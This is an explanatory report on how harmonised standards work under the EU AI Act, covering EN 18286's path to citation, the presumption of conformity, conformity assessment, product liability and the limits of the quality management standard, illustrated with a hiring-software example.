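# Presumption of conformity under the EU AI Act: how harmonised standards shape what AI developers optimise for

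## What are harmonised standards, and why does the AI Act depend on them?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It bans a few uses and places light duties or none on most systems. Its safety and rights requirements apply mainly to the high-risk systems in between, such as hiring software or the AI inside a medical device. Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

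The Act states those duties in general terms. For example, a provider must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but the Act gives no figure. EU legislators left that kind of detail to harmonised standards, which are European standards that a recognised standards body writes at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, to support an EU law. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal of the EU (a step known as citation), a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity. Authorities then assume the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

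### A division of labour from 1985

EU product law has worked this way for four decades. Before that, the European Community tried to write technical detail into its directives. Each directive needed the unanimous agreement of the member governments, and negotiations over a single type of product could take years. In May 1985 the governments agreed on the New Approach. Laws would set only "essential requirements", meaning the results a product has to achieve, and private standards bodies would write the technical specifications. Manufacturers would not have to follow those specifications, but authorities would presume that a product built to them met the law. Directives on pressure vessels and toys followed within about three years, and directives on machinery, lifts and medical devices came later.

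Regulation 1025/2012 currently governs how the Commission requests a standard, how the European standards organisations accept or decline the request, and how the Commission checks the result. The regulation recognises three such organisations. The two that matter most for AI, CEN and CENELEC, are private bodies whose members are national standards bodies such as DIN in Germany.

Legislators carried this arrangement into the AI Act almost unchanged, but the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety. The European Commission's current request to the standards bodies, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), therefore requires standards that help eliminate or minimise risks to both. Engineers have long experience of testing whether pressure vessels will burst, but much less settled practice for judging whether a hiring system's ranking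 of job applicants is fair or discriminatory.

### What the law requires of a high-risk system

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) gives hiring as one of its main examples of high-risk use. If a firm sells software for ranking job applications, Articles 9 to 15 of the Act govern the software, and Article 17 governs the firm.

- **Risk management (Article 9).** The firm has to identify what could go wrong over the system's whole life, take measures against it and test whether they work. One obvious risk is that the software marks down people who took time out of work to raise children.
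- **Data (Article 10).** The applications used for training and testing must be relevant and "sufficiently representative", and the firm must examine them for bias.
- **Technical documentation (Article 11).** Before selling the software, the firm draws up a file from which an authority can judge whether it complies.
- **Record-keeping (Article 12).** The software logs events automatically, so that someone can later trace how it behaved.
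- **Information for users (Article 13).** Employers receive instructions that cover the software's purpose, its accuracy and its known limits.
- **Human oversight (Article 14).** A recruiter must be able to understand the ranking well enough to doubt it, and to override it.
- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15).** The software has to perform consistently, cope with errors and resist tampering.
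- **Quality management (Article 17).** The firm keeps written policies and procedures for all of this, including for monitoring the software after sale.

The Act does not specify how many applications, from which groups, make a hiring tool's data set "sufficiently representative", or which measure of accuracy to use for a ranking of candidates when nobody knows how the rejected ones would have done in the job. The provider of a hiring tool also carries out its own conformity assessment (the check before sale that a system meets the law), so no outside body settles these questions at that stage.

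Standards are meant to spell out what the Act's general requirements mean in practice. The European Commission asked for technical specifications of each requirement and, where applicable, testing procedures and "objectively verifiable criteria" for judging whether a system meets them. Without such criteria, each firm would interpret the word "appropriate" in its own way, and the authorities of the 27 member states might each interpret it differently too.

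### From request to citation

EN 18286, which covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, is the only AI Act standard to have completed the process so far, and its history shows the stages involved.

The process began on 22 May 2023, when the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including quality management. The two organisations accepted, though Regulation 1025/2012 allowed them to refuse.

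JTC 21, the joint technical committee on AI that CEN and CENELEC had set up in June 2021, took on the drafting. The Danish standards body runs its secretariat, according to CEN-CENELEC. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings but do not write the text, according to the European Commission's FAQ on the standards. The committee would normally have looked for an international standard to adopt, and ISO/IEC 42001 already covered AI management systems. But the Commission found that the standard's goals and definitions did not match the quality management system in the Act, so JTC 21 had to produce a new standard.

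The next stage was the public enquiry, in which national standards bodies publish the draft, collect comments from anyone, and vote. The enquiry for EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to a copy of the Commission's standardisation page on Longterm Wiki. The drafters then consider the comments, and the national bodies ordinarily hold a formal vote on the final text, although CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that AI Act drafts with a positive enquiry vote could skip it.

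According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026. They announced its publication at the end of the month. Publication changed very little legally, despite CEN-CENELEC's statement that "This standard changes everything," because a standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites it.

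Before citing a standard, the Commission assesses whether it covers the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. An annex in the standard, usually called Annex ZA, helps with this by matching clauses to articles of the law. The Commission cited EN 18286 on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, nearly 41 months after the request and a little under a year after the enquiry opened.

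Use of the standard is still voluntary. The firm with the ranking software can design its quality management system some other way, or start from ISO/IEC 42001 and fill the gaps. It must still comply with Article 17, because the duty comes from the Act, and if it doesn't use the standard, it has to demonstrate compliance by its own means.

### How late standards moved the law

The Commission made its 2023 request more than a year before the AI Act was final, based on the proposal. In theory this saved time, but experts had to draft technical rules for a legal text still under negotiation. The first deadline was April 2025, and by September 2024 CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays.

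After that deadline had passed, the Commission repealed the request and replaced it on 23 June 2025 with a new one, C(2025) 3871. The new request covered the same ten areas but followed the final Act, and it set a deadline of 31 August 2025. It also gave CEN and CENELEC up to two months to submit an updated work programme, so they could submit the programme as late as about a week before the standards were due. They missed the 31 August deadline too. The new request expires on 28 February 2027.

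The original timetable looks unrealistic. The Commission puts the average time to develop a standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), but the 2023 request allowed 23 months for ten areas that the Commission later described as technically complex and novel. If that average counts the same stages, EN 18286 was developed faster than average but still came out more than a year late.

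Meanwhile the duties themselves were approaching. Those for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, hiring among them, were to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, on 27 July, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. Recital 40 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) contains the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
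|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament and the Council said they changed the date because the standards were late, guidance was missing, and member states had been slow to appoint national authorities. They judged that keeping the old date would have raised compliance costs too much.

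Nobody has to follow harmonised standards, and the AI Act's duties could legally have applied in August 2026 without any in place. In practice, legislators were unwilling to enforce terms such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently representative" before someone had worked out what they mean for a real system. When the law starts to protect people therefore depends partly on how quickly the drafting committee finishes the standards.

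A longer delay also lets more systems avoid the high-risk requirements after they take effect. Under a grace period in the Act, a system already on the market by then is exempt as long as its design does not change significantly. Recital 39 of the amending regulation extends this to later units of the same type and model. A ranking tool first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep reaching new customers for years without meeting the requirements.

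Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the real problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendment is mostly cosmetic: "Brussels only bought (itself) more time." The criticism seems fair as far as the standards are concerned, since moving a date does not speed up the committees writing them.

To try to speed up drafting, the Commission separately proposed a new regulation in October 2026 that would repeal Regulation 1025/2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). According to EUbusiness, the proposal contains clearer deadlines and would let interim documents support conformity while a full standard is being drafted. The Commission expects the average drafting time to fall from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to examine the text, so JTC 21 continues under the old rules for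 now.

### What exists in December 2026

The Commission has cited one standard, and the rest are drafts. The latest official count comes from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the implementation timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026. By that count, no other standard has been published, so none is waiting only for the Commission to cite it. In the table, "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

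| Area in the Commission's request | Article of the AI Act | Main standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 | Published July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Data governance and quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12, 13, 14 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Accuracy, robustness | 15 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
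| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | Conformity assessment framework | Draft |

The standardisation request does not list technical documentation, the subject of Article 11, as a separate item. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview report on how the standards fit together, but it is purely informative and will not give a presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

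Providers can start preparing from a draft standard, at the risk that the final version will differ. For example, iTeh Standards sells the cybersecurity draft, *prEN 18282* (2026), in a Slovenian edition dated 1 July 2026.

For now, the firm with the ranking software can obtain a presumption of conformity for how it organises itself, but not for its data, its accuracy or the recruiter's ability to overrule the ranking. EN 18286 took 349 days from the opening of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, a draft standard on any of these that entered enquiry in the first week of December 2026 would be cited in the second half of November 2027, only about two weeks before the duties for hiring tools begin.

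## What does a provider gain by following a cited standard?

A provider that follows a cited standard mainly gains an easier way to prove compliance, because regulators start by presuming that its system complies. Its duties under the AI Act, and the maximum fines for breaching them, are the same whether or not it uses a standard. The standard helps much less when an injured person sues, because EU liability law has no rule that a compliant product counts as safe.

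### What Article 40(1) covers

The presumption comes from one sentence in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40*. Its most important limit is that authorities presume conformity only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements".

Because only cited standards count, a hiring firm gets no presumption from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or from designing its data checks around a JTC 21 draft. The Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, for example because it considers one clause too weak, and the presumption then doesn't extend to that clause. (Common specifications, which the Commission may write itself when suitable standards are missing, have the same effect as cited standards.)

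A firm can follow part of a standard and get part of the presumption. For example, if it followed the clauses on recording where its data came from but not those on testing for bias, it would have to show by other means that it had examined the data for bias properly.

Even a firm that follows every clause of a standard needs to know which legal requirements the standard covers. Suppose a future data standard describes how to test for bias by sex and age but does not mention disability. Article 10 requires providers to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and EU law prohibits disability discrimination in hiring. Whether the firm has a presumption of conformity on disability would depend largely on the table in the standard's Annex ZA. If the table lists the Article 10 requirement as only partly covered, the firm has to prove the rest of its compliance itself. If the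 table lists it as fully covered, the firm can rely on the presumption, and an authority that disagrees has to challenge the standard.

On a literal reading of Article 40(1), a provider that follows EN 18286, the only standard cited so far, gets no presumption of conformity. For high-risk systems, the presumption covers the requirements in Section 2 of Chapter III (Articles 8 to 15), but EN 18286 supports Article 17, which is in Section 3. In its 2025 request to the standards bodies, the European Commission described the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15.

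Good arguments support a broader reading. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 added a passage to Article 40(2) about standards for AI in products that other EU laws also cover. The passage refers to a presumption of conformity with both Section 2 and Section 3, so legislators seem to have assumed that a presumption could cover both. The Commission would also have had little reason to cite EN 18286 if citation had no legal effect. Still, legislators left Article 40(1) unchanged. Authorities will probably accept the presumption for Article 17, but a firm that faces a large fine over its quality management system can't be certain that a court will.

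### Two providers of the same hiring tool

Suppose it is 2028 and the Commission has cited standards for data and accuracy. Firm A and Firm B sell identical software for ranking job applications. Firm A followed the standards, while Firm B used its own methods, perhaps because its researchers thought those methods would catch more bias.

Both firms must draw up a technical file before they sell the software, and Annex IV of the Act lists what goes into it. Under point 7, Firm A lists the harmonised standards it applied, in full or in part. Firm B has to describe in detail how it met the requirements in Section 2, and list any other standards or technical specifications it used. For the data requirement, for example, Firm A can give the number and title of the data standard, while Firm B might have to explain which applicants it expects the software to rank, which groups it compared, and why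 it considers its sample large enough.

The rest of the file is the same for both firms. Annex IV, as published by the European Commission, requires them to explain why their performance metrics suit the system, describe their risk management in detail, and set out the foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of discrimination. Firm A also needs good records, because the presumption only protects a system that conforms to the standard. If the standard requires a particular test, Firm A should be able to produce the results.

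Now suppose applicants complain that the software marks down people who took parental leave. A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products already on the market, starts to evaluate the software. Both firms have to hand over the documentation the authority needs, and the authority can examine their training data.

Once Firm A shows that it followed the data standard, the authority has to treat the data requirement as met unless the authority can show otherwise. The European Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to public authorities, and expects cited standards to reduce the risk of legal challenges. Firm B has to persuade the authority that its own method achieves what Article 10 requires. Nobody presumes that Firm B has broken the law, but under Article 16 a provider must demonstrate conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

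The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. If the authority's statisticians disagreed about whether the training data contained enough people returning from parental leave, Firm A could keep selling its software unchanged. Firm B might have to collect more data or retrain the system, even if its method was at least as good as the standard. The difference is probably smaller for fines, since an authority would normally have to prove an infringement before fining either firm.

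### How an authority can get past the presumption

If the authority still believes that Firm A's data is inadequate, it has several possible arguments:

- **Firm A did not follow the standard.** It may have skipped a test, or changed the software afterwards without repeating it. Firm A then has no presumption. It also lacks the detailed explanation of its methods that Firm B had to write.
- **The standard does not cover the problem.** This is the disability example above. The presumption never applied to that part of the requirement.
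- **The standard is not good enough.** Firm A did everything in it, but the system still falls short of Article 10.

Only the argument that the standard is not good enough rebuts the presumption. Article 40(1) contains no words such as "unless proven otherwise", but Article 79 shows that rebuttal is possible. An authority that restricts a system and notifies the Commission and the other member states must give reasons. According to the text of Article 79(6) published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, one possible reason is "shortcomings in the harmonised standards". That reason would make no sense if following a standard were conclusive proof of compliance.

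Authorities are unlikely to use it often, because checking whether Firm A skipped a step is much easier. The Commission has already found that the standard covers the legal requirement, so a national authority would be telling the Commission that it was wrong. The authority would also have to work out for itself what "sufficiently representative" means, which the standard was meant to settle.

If the authority does find non-compliance, both firms face the same consequences. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority requires corrective action, which can include withdrawing or recalling the system. If the provider doesn't act, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system.

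Under Article 82, an authority can also act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act. If it finds that the system still puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, it must require the provider to remove the risk. Firm A could therefore show that its data complies and still have to change its software.

### The fines

Under Article 99 of the Act, a provider that breaches its duties for a high-risk system can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two amounts.

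In July 2026, the European Union extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", which are somewhat larger firms. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €120 million now faces a maximum fine of €3.6 million for such a breach, down from €15 million.

These limits apply equally to Firm A and Firm B. Following the standard could still affect the size of a fine, because authorities must consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent and what technical and organisational measures the firm took. A firm that carefully followed a standard that later proved inadequate has a good case for a small fine or none.

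A firm that falsely claims to have followed a standard risks a separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for giving an authority incorrect or misleading information. For smaller firms, the cap is again the lower of the two amounts.

### Who checks the system before sale

One might expect a firm that follows a standard to avoid an outside inspection. For most high-risk systems there is no such inspection to avoid. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out the rules, though the page still shows the old text for products in Annex I. The current position is as follows:

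| Type of high-risk system | If the provider fully applied cited standards | If it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider chooses between checking the system itself and using a notified body | A notified body must check it |
| Other uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | The provider checks it itself | The provider checks it itself |
| AI in products covered by the laws in Section A of Annex I | The product law decides, and some of these laws allow a self-check | The product law decides, but a self-check that depends on applying standards is not available |

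A notified body is an independent organisation that national authorities have designated to carry out conformity assessments. The Act calls it "internal control" when the provider does the assessment itself. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17 and reviews the technical file to confirm that the AI system meets the requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match the file. Firm A and Firm B would both use this procedure, so following the standards doesn't save Firm A an inspection.

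Biometric systems are different because the provider's use of harmonised standards affects who assesses them. The category covers remote identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, and software that sorts people by their biometric data or infers their emotions. A company that sells software for detecting anger in callers' voices can assess that software itself if it has applied harmonised standards in full. If it has applied them only in part, or none exist, a notified body must examine its quality management system and technical documentation. That costs money and takes time, and the notified body can refuse to issue a certificate.

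Even a provider of facial recognition for the police can assess its own product if it has fully applied the harmonised standards. This gives biometric firms a strong reason to use standards, but it also removes the independent check from some of the most intrusive systems the Act allows. The rule presumably exists because a detailed standard leaves the provider fewer judgements to get wrong. This helps only if the provider follows the standard properly, and no outsider verifies that before the system goes on sale.

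If the Commission hasn't cited a standard for any Section 2 requirement when the rules begin to apply in December 2027, every new biometric system will need to be assessed by a notified body. Further delay to the standards would therefore increase outside scrutiny of these systems.

The outcome is less clear if the Commission had cited only some of the standards by then. For Annex I products, Article 43(3) requires standards "covering all requirements" in Section 2, but Article 43(1), on biometric systems, has no such phrase. A biometric provider that assessed itself using an incomplete set of standards would take a considerable risk, because an authority could later decide the whole assessment was invalid.

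Manufacturers that put high-risk AI in products such as toys or lifts can use cited AI standards to keep any option they already have to assess the product themselves. EU toy law, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own toy if it has applied harmonised standards covering all the relevant safety requirements. If the toy contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer keeps this option only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Section 2 of the AI Act. The European Union confirmed in July 2026 that adding high-risk AI to a product does not by itself oblige the manufacturer to use an outside assessor.

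The rule for hiring tools could change without a new law. Article 43(6) empowers the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to the other uses in Annex III. It must first consider how well self-assessment prevents or minimises risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. If the Commission extended the procedure to hiring tools, Firm A and Firm B would both need an outside assessment, unless it also gave hiring-tool providers the exemption that biometric providers get when they apply standards.

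### What the presumption is worth in a contract dispute

Everything so far concerns regulators. Customers and injured people bring claims under other laws, and a judge in those cases may not have to apply the presumption.

The leading case is *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in 2016. It concerned crushed stone under the floors of a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin. After construction, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. James Elliott Construction spent €1.5 million on repairs and sought compensation from Irish Asphalt, which had supplied the stone.

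The Irish High Court found that pyrite in the stone had caused the damage. Tests showed that stone from the building did not meet the harmonised standard, particularly for sulphur content. The court held that Irish Asphalt had broken its contract, because Irish sales law required goods to be of "merchantable quality" and fit for their purpose.

On appeal, Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU court whether that court could interpret a harmonised standard at all. It also asked whether a buyer could prove a breach only with the tests in the standard, carried out when the stone was produced or supplied, and whether an Irish judge had to presume that stone made to the standard was fit for sale.

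The Court of Justice of the European Union held that it could interpret a cited harmonised standard because such a standard "forms part of EU law". A private body had written the text, but the Commission had initiated and monitored the work, and the standard took legal effect only when the Commission published its reference. The Court's other answers did not help the supplier of the stone. An Irish judge did not have to apply the presumption in a contract dispute, because the presumption existed to let construction products circulate freely within the EU and the directive behind it did not harmonise national sales law. The standard also did not dictate how or when the buyer had to prove that the stone was unsuitable.

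An employer that buys Firm A's software could rely on the same reasoning. If the rankings are little better than chance, the employer can sue for breach of contract, and Firm A cannot defeat the claim just by showing that it followed a cited standard. The standard may still be useful evidence. If the contract also requires Firm A to follow the standard, doing so fulfils that particular promise.

*James Elliott* is an imperfect precedent for AI. The stone had failed the standard, so the judges did not have to decide what happens when a fully compliant product causes a loss. In addition, the directive in that case aimed only to remove barriers to trade, while the AI Act is also meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider could therefore argue that a presumption under the AI Act deserves more weight in court.

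That argument looks weak. Article 40(1) creates a presumption of conformity with requirements of the AI Act but does not mention contracts or compensation. Recital 9 also states that people keep their existing rights and remedies under other EU laws, including compensation for defective products. It would be strange if a law meant to protect people made it harder for them to recover their losses.

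Because standards have been found to be part of EU law, a national judge who is unsure what a clause means can ask the EU court, whose interpretation prevails over the drafting committee's. A firm that follows a clause as its consultants understand it could therefore find out years later that the clause required more.

### Compliance and product liability

Injured people can claim compensation under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers software and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer.

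If the AI in an insulin pump miscalculates a dose and the patient falls into a coma, the patient has to prove three things to get compensation: that they were injured, that the pump was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

If the patient shows that the pump did not comply with a mandatory safety requirement, and that the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of injury, the court must presume that the pump was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. According to recital 46, the presumption covers products that lack a legally required means of logging information about their operation. Article 12 of the AI Act requires such logging for high-risk systems.

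Departing from a standard does not have this effect, because standards are voluntary. If the pump's manufacturer used its own methods, the patient would have to show that those methods failed to meet the law itself.

A patient cannot use a breach of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices to establish a defect until those requirements start to apply in August 2028. The wait would presumably be longer for devices that remain exempt under the Act's grace period. Other safety laws, such as the EU's medical device rules, already apply to these devices.

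### Is compliance a defence?

Following a cited standard generally doesn't protect a provider from liability for a defective product. The EU's Product Liability Directive contains no presumption that a compliant product is safe. A court has to consider the relevant safety requirements, but also the product's design and instructions, how people can be expected to use it, and any ability to keep learning after sale. It could find an insulin pump defective even if the manufacturer had followed every cited standard. Under recital 31, a manufacturer also cannot avoid liability simply by listing every conceivable side effect.

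Manufacturers that had no choice have a narrow defence. Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". Recital 49 explains that compliance must have been "precisely the reason" for the defect. An example would be a law that required every pump to use a particular dosing formula that turned out to be dangerous.

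Following a harmonised standard is unlikely to be enough for this defence. Although *James Elliott* made these standards part of EU law, that does not make them compulsory. If the manufacturer could legally have chosen a safer design, it is hard to see how the law caused the defect. The defence might work if the Act itself left no alternative to what the standard prescribed, but its requirements are so general that this will be rare.

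Another defence applies if the manufacturer proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough to reveal the defect while the product was under its control. Following the latest standard is some evidence of this, but the test is the most advanced accessible knowledge, and a standard that took years to write may already be behind the research. Because manufacturers often keep control of software through updates, they may have to keep up with new findings long after the first sale. Member states can restrict this defence.

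The presumption in Article 40(1) could still come up in such a case. If the patient alleges a breach of the AI Act, the court has to decide whether the pump complied with the Act, which is the question the presumption addresses. The manufacturer would have a better argument than Irish Asphalt had, because that case concerned national sales law. No court has decided the point. The presumption would probably have little practical effect, since the patient has to prove the breach anyway. Even if the patient failed to prove one, the court could still find that the pump was less safe than people are entitled to expect.

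Following a standard helps indirectly, because it makes a breach of the law less likely and leaves the manufacturer with test results to show the court. But those records can also help the patient, since they could show that a required test revealed the problem. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant documents. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court must presume a defect.

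The patient may not need to explain how the AI went wrong. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove that the pump was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court must presume this once the patient shows that it is likely. Recital 48 mentions claims that would require explaining how an AI system works internally. A manufacturer that followed a standard would still have to answer such a claim with evidence about the pump itself.

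### Discrimination falls outside

The new directive offers little to people whom Firm A's software treats unfairly. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Under Recital 24, discrimination, privacy infringements and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who developed a medically recognised psychological illness after repeated rejections might have a claim, but would have to link the illness to a defect in the software. Most rejected applicants would have no claim under this law, even if the software clearly breached Article 10 of the AI Act.

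In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to make it easier to sue over harm from AI when someone was at fault. The Commission gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example. Under the directive, courts could have ordered providers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant showed that a provider had breached certain AI Act requirements, including those on data and accuracy, courts could also have presumed that the breach caused the system's harmful output. A provider's compliance with the Act would then have mattered directly in discrimination cases, and standards would probably have become important evidence.

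In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Claims based on fault therefore remain mostly a matter of national law, and the weight a court gives to a harmonised standard when deciding whether a firm was careless may differ between countries.

A rejected applicant can still use discrimination law, usually against the employer. Under the EU's equality directives, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate. Showing that its software supplier followed a cited standard would not be enough by itself. If the employer loses, it can try to recover its losses from Firm A under their contract. Firm A would then be in much the same position as Irish Asphalt, before a court that does not have to apply the presumption.

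## What does the first cited standard, EN 18286, require and leave out?

EN 18286 requires a provider to have procedures for developing, testing and monitoring its AI systems, and to keep records showing that it follows them. It doesn't set a minimum accuracy, a maximum gap between groups of applicants or a limit on risk. The first presumption of conformity under the AI Act therefore covers a firm's procedures and records, and is little evidence that its hiring software treats people fairly.

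### Quality means compliance

A quality management system usually helps a firm satisfy its customers, and ISO 9001, the best-known international standard for such systems, includes customers' expectations in its concept of quality. JTC 21 removed customers from the concept. The public-enquiry draft, which Slovenia's standards body issued as CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defined quality as the characteristics that fulfil regulatory requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) presented the same definition in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, a July webinar for the British standards body BSI, and pointed out that it brings the people affected by an AI system into the concept of quality.

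EN 18286 does not count the employer's satisfaction towards quality. This matters for hiring tools because the employer buys the software, but its mistakes harm applicants. An employer might be delighted with a tool that cuts 500 applications to 20 in a minute, even if it marks down parents.

The definition also lets a firm achieve quality by doing no more than the law requires. If the law requires almost nothing of a product, the word loses most of its meaning. Naderi and colleagues examined whether providers of systems that are not high-risk could use the standard. They judged that about 47% of the clauses would work as written, 37% would need reinterpretation, and 16%, including the compliance strategy and post-market monitoring, would have no real content. They warned that the certified "quality" of such a provider "collapses toward an empty statement" without a clear statement of which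 requirements applied.

### What a provider has to produce

Part of the standard deals with the organisation's management, staff, planning and internal reviews. The rest covers each AI system from the first idea to retirement. The provider decides which systems its quality management system includes, and must keep evidence for each of them.

An assessor might be an inspector from an authority or an auditor from a notified body. For hiring software, it will often be the provider's own employee. The draft let firms keep their documentation in any format, so the last column of the table gives typical examples.

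| Demand | What the provider has to do | What an assessor would see |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory strategy | Identify the legal requirements and choose how to meet each one | A list of requirements with the chosen standard or method beside each, and a plan for conformity assessment |
| Design control | Turn the legal requirements into specifications for the particular system | A specification, minutes of design reviews, and a history of versions and approvals |
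| Testing | Check that the system meets its specification and that the specification suits the intended use | Test plans with pass marks, dated results and a signed release decision |
| Data management | Control how staff collect, label, filter and store data | An inventory showing where each set of job applications came from and what staff removed |
| Risk management | Build the risk management system from Article 9 into everyday development | A register of possible harms, the people affected, the measures taken and the remaining risk |
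| Post-market monitoring | Collect and analyse information about the system after sale | A monitoring plan, a complaints log and regular performance reports |
| Incident reporting | Recognise serious incidents and tell the authorities in time | A procedure with deadlines and named contacts, and copies of any reports sent |
| Responsibilities | Set a quality policy, assign roles and make sure staff are competent | A signed policy, job descriptions, training records and minutes of management reviews |

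The compliance strategy connects EN 18286 to the other standards. For each requirement in Section 2 of the Act, the draft let the provider use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard or another technical solution. In one of its examples, a maker of AI fall detectors relied on a method its own engineers developed after studying the risks. Because the Commission has not yet cited any other AI Act standard, a hiring firm has to use other standards or its own methods for most of the requirements.

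The draft also had no normative references, so it made no other document compulsory. Under that draft, a firm could conform fully to the quality management standard while ignoring everything JTC 21 is writing about data, risk and accuracy.

The rules on testing distinguish verification, which confirms that a system meets its specification, from validation, which also confirms that the specification is adequate for the intended use. The draft gave the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which someone could also validate for human serum. Similarly, software that ranks engineers well could pass every test in its specification and still be useless for ranking nurses.

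Under the draft, a provider could check that its safeguards against risks to fundamental rights work by consulting affected people or groups that represent them, running trials in real conditions, asking independent experts to review the system, or approaching the bodies that enforce these rights. These methods appeared in a note as options the provider "can" use. The law firm CMS explained in *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* that the presumption comes from complying with the normative clauses, such as those containing the word "shall". The draft's annex on consulting people about their rights was also informative, which in a standard means guidance. A hiring firm that consulted no applicants would therefore probably not lose the presumption for that reason alone.

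EN 18286 mostly requires the firm to have processes for handling data and risk, and leaves the substantive requirements to other standards. Its draft took the definitions of harm, risk and severity from prEN 18228, the unfinished standard on risk management. If JTC 21 changes those definitions before finishing prEN 18228, the two standards could define the same terms differently.

The duties after sale cover more than physical injuries and customer complaints. Under the Act, a serious incident includes a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, so a discriminatory ranking tool can cause a serious incident without physically hurting anybody. Providers generally must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within two days if the infringement is widespread. The draft's definition of a complaint did not require it to come from a customer, so an email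 from a rejected applicant who claims that the software harmed her would qualify.

According to BSI's *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, the published version of EN 18286 contains requirements and guidance on environmental sustainability. Article 17 doesn't mention that subject, so following those clauses adds nothing to a provider's presumption of conformity with the article.

### What Annex ZA covers

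Annex ZA of EN 18286 lists two provisions of the Act that the standard covers. One is Article 17(1), which sets out the 13 elements of a quality management system. The other is the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before sale and keep it up to date. The annex also states that using the standard alone is not enough to comply with the Act.

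Several of the 13 elements are procedures for carrying out duties found elsewhere in the Act. Article 17(1) requires a procedure for reporting serious incidents, while Article 73 requires the report itself. A firm with an excellent procedure that reports an incident a month late has still broken Article 73, and EN 18286 gives it no presumption of conformity with that article. The standard likewise covers procedures for risk management and monitoring but gives no presumption for the duties themselves in Articles 9 and 72. The entry for Article 11(1) covers only when the firm prepares the file and whether it updates it. Other parts of Article 11 deal with what the file must contain and prove.

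Annex ZA leaves out Article 17(2) to (4), which adapt the duty to particular kinds of provider:

- **Article 17(2)** lets firms scale the system to their size, provided they keep the rigour and level of protection that compliance requires. A small firm that simplifies its procedures therefore gets no presumption that it simplified them by the right amount.
- **Article 17(3)** lets firms that already need a quality management system under another EU law, such as medical device makers, build the AI elements into it.
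- **Article 17(4)** treats banks and other financial institutions as meeting most of the duty if they follow the internal governance rules in financial services law.

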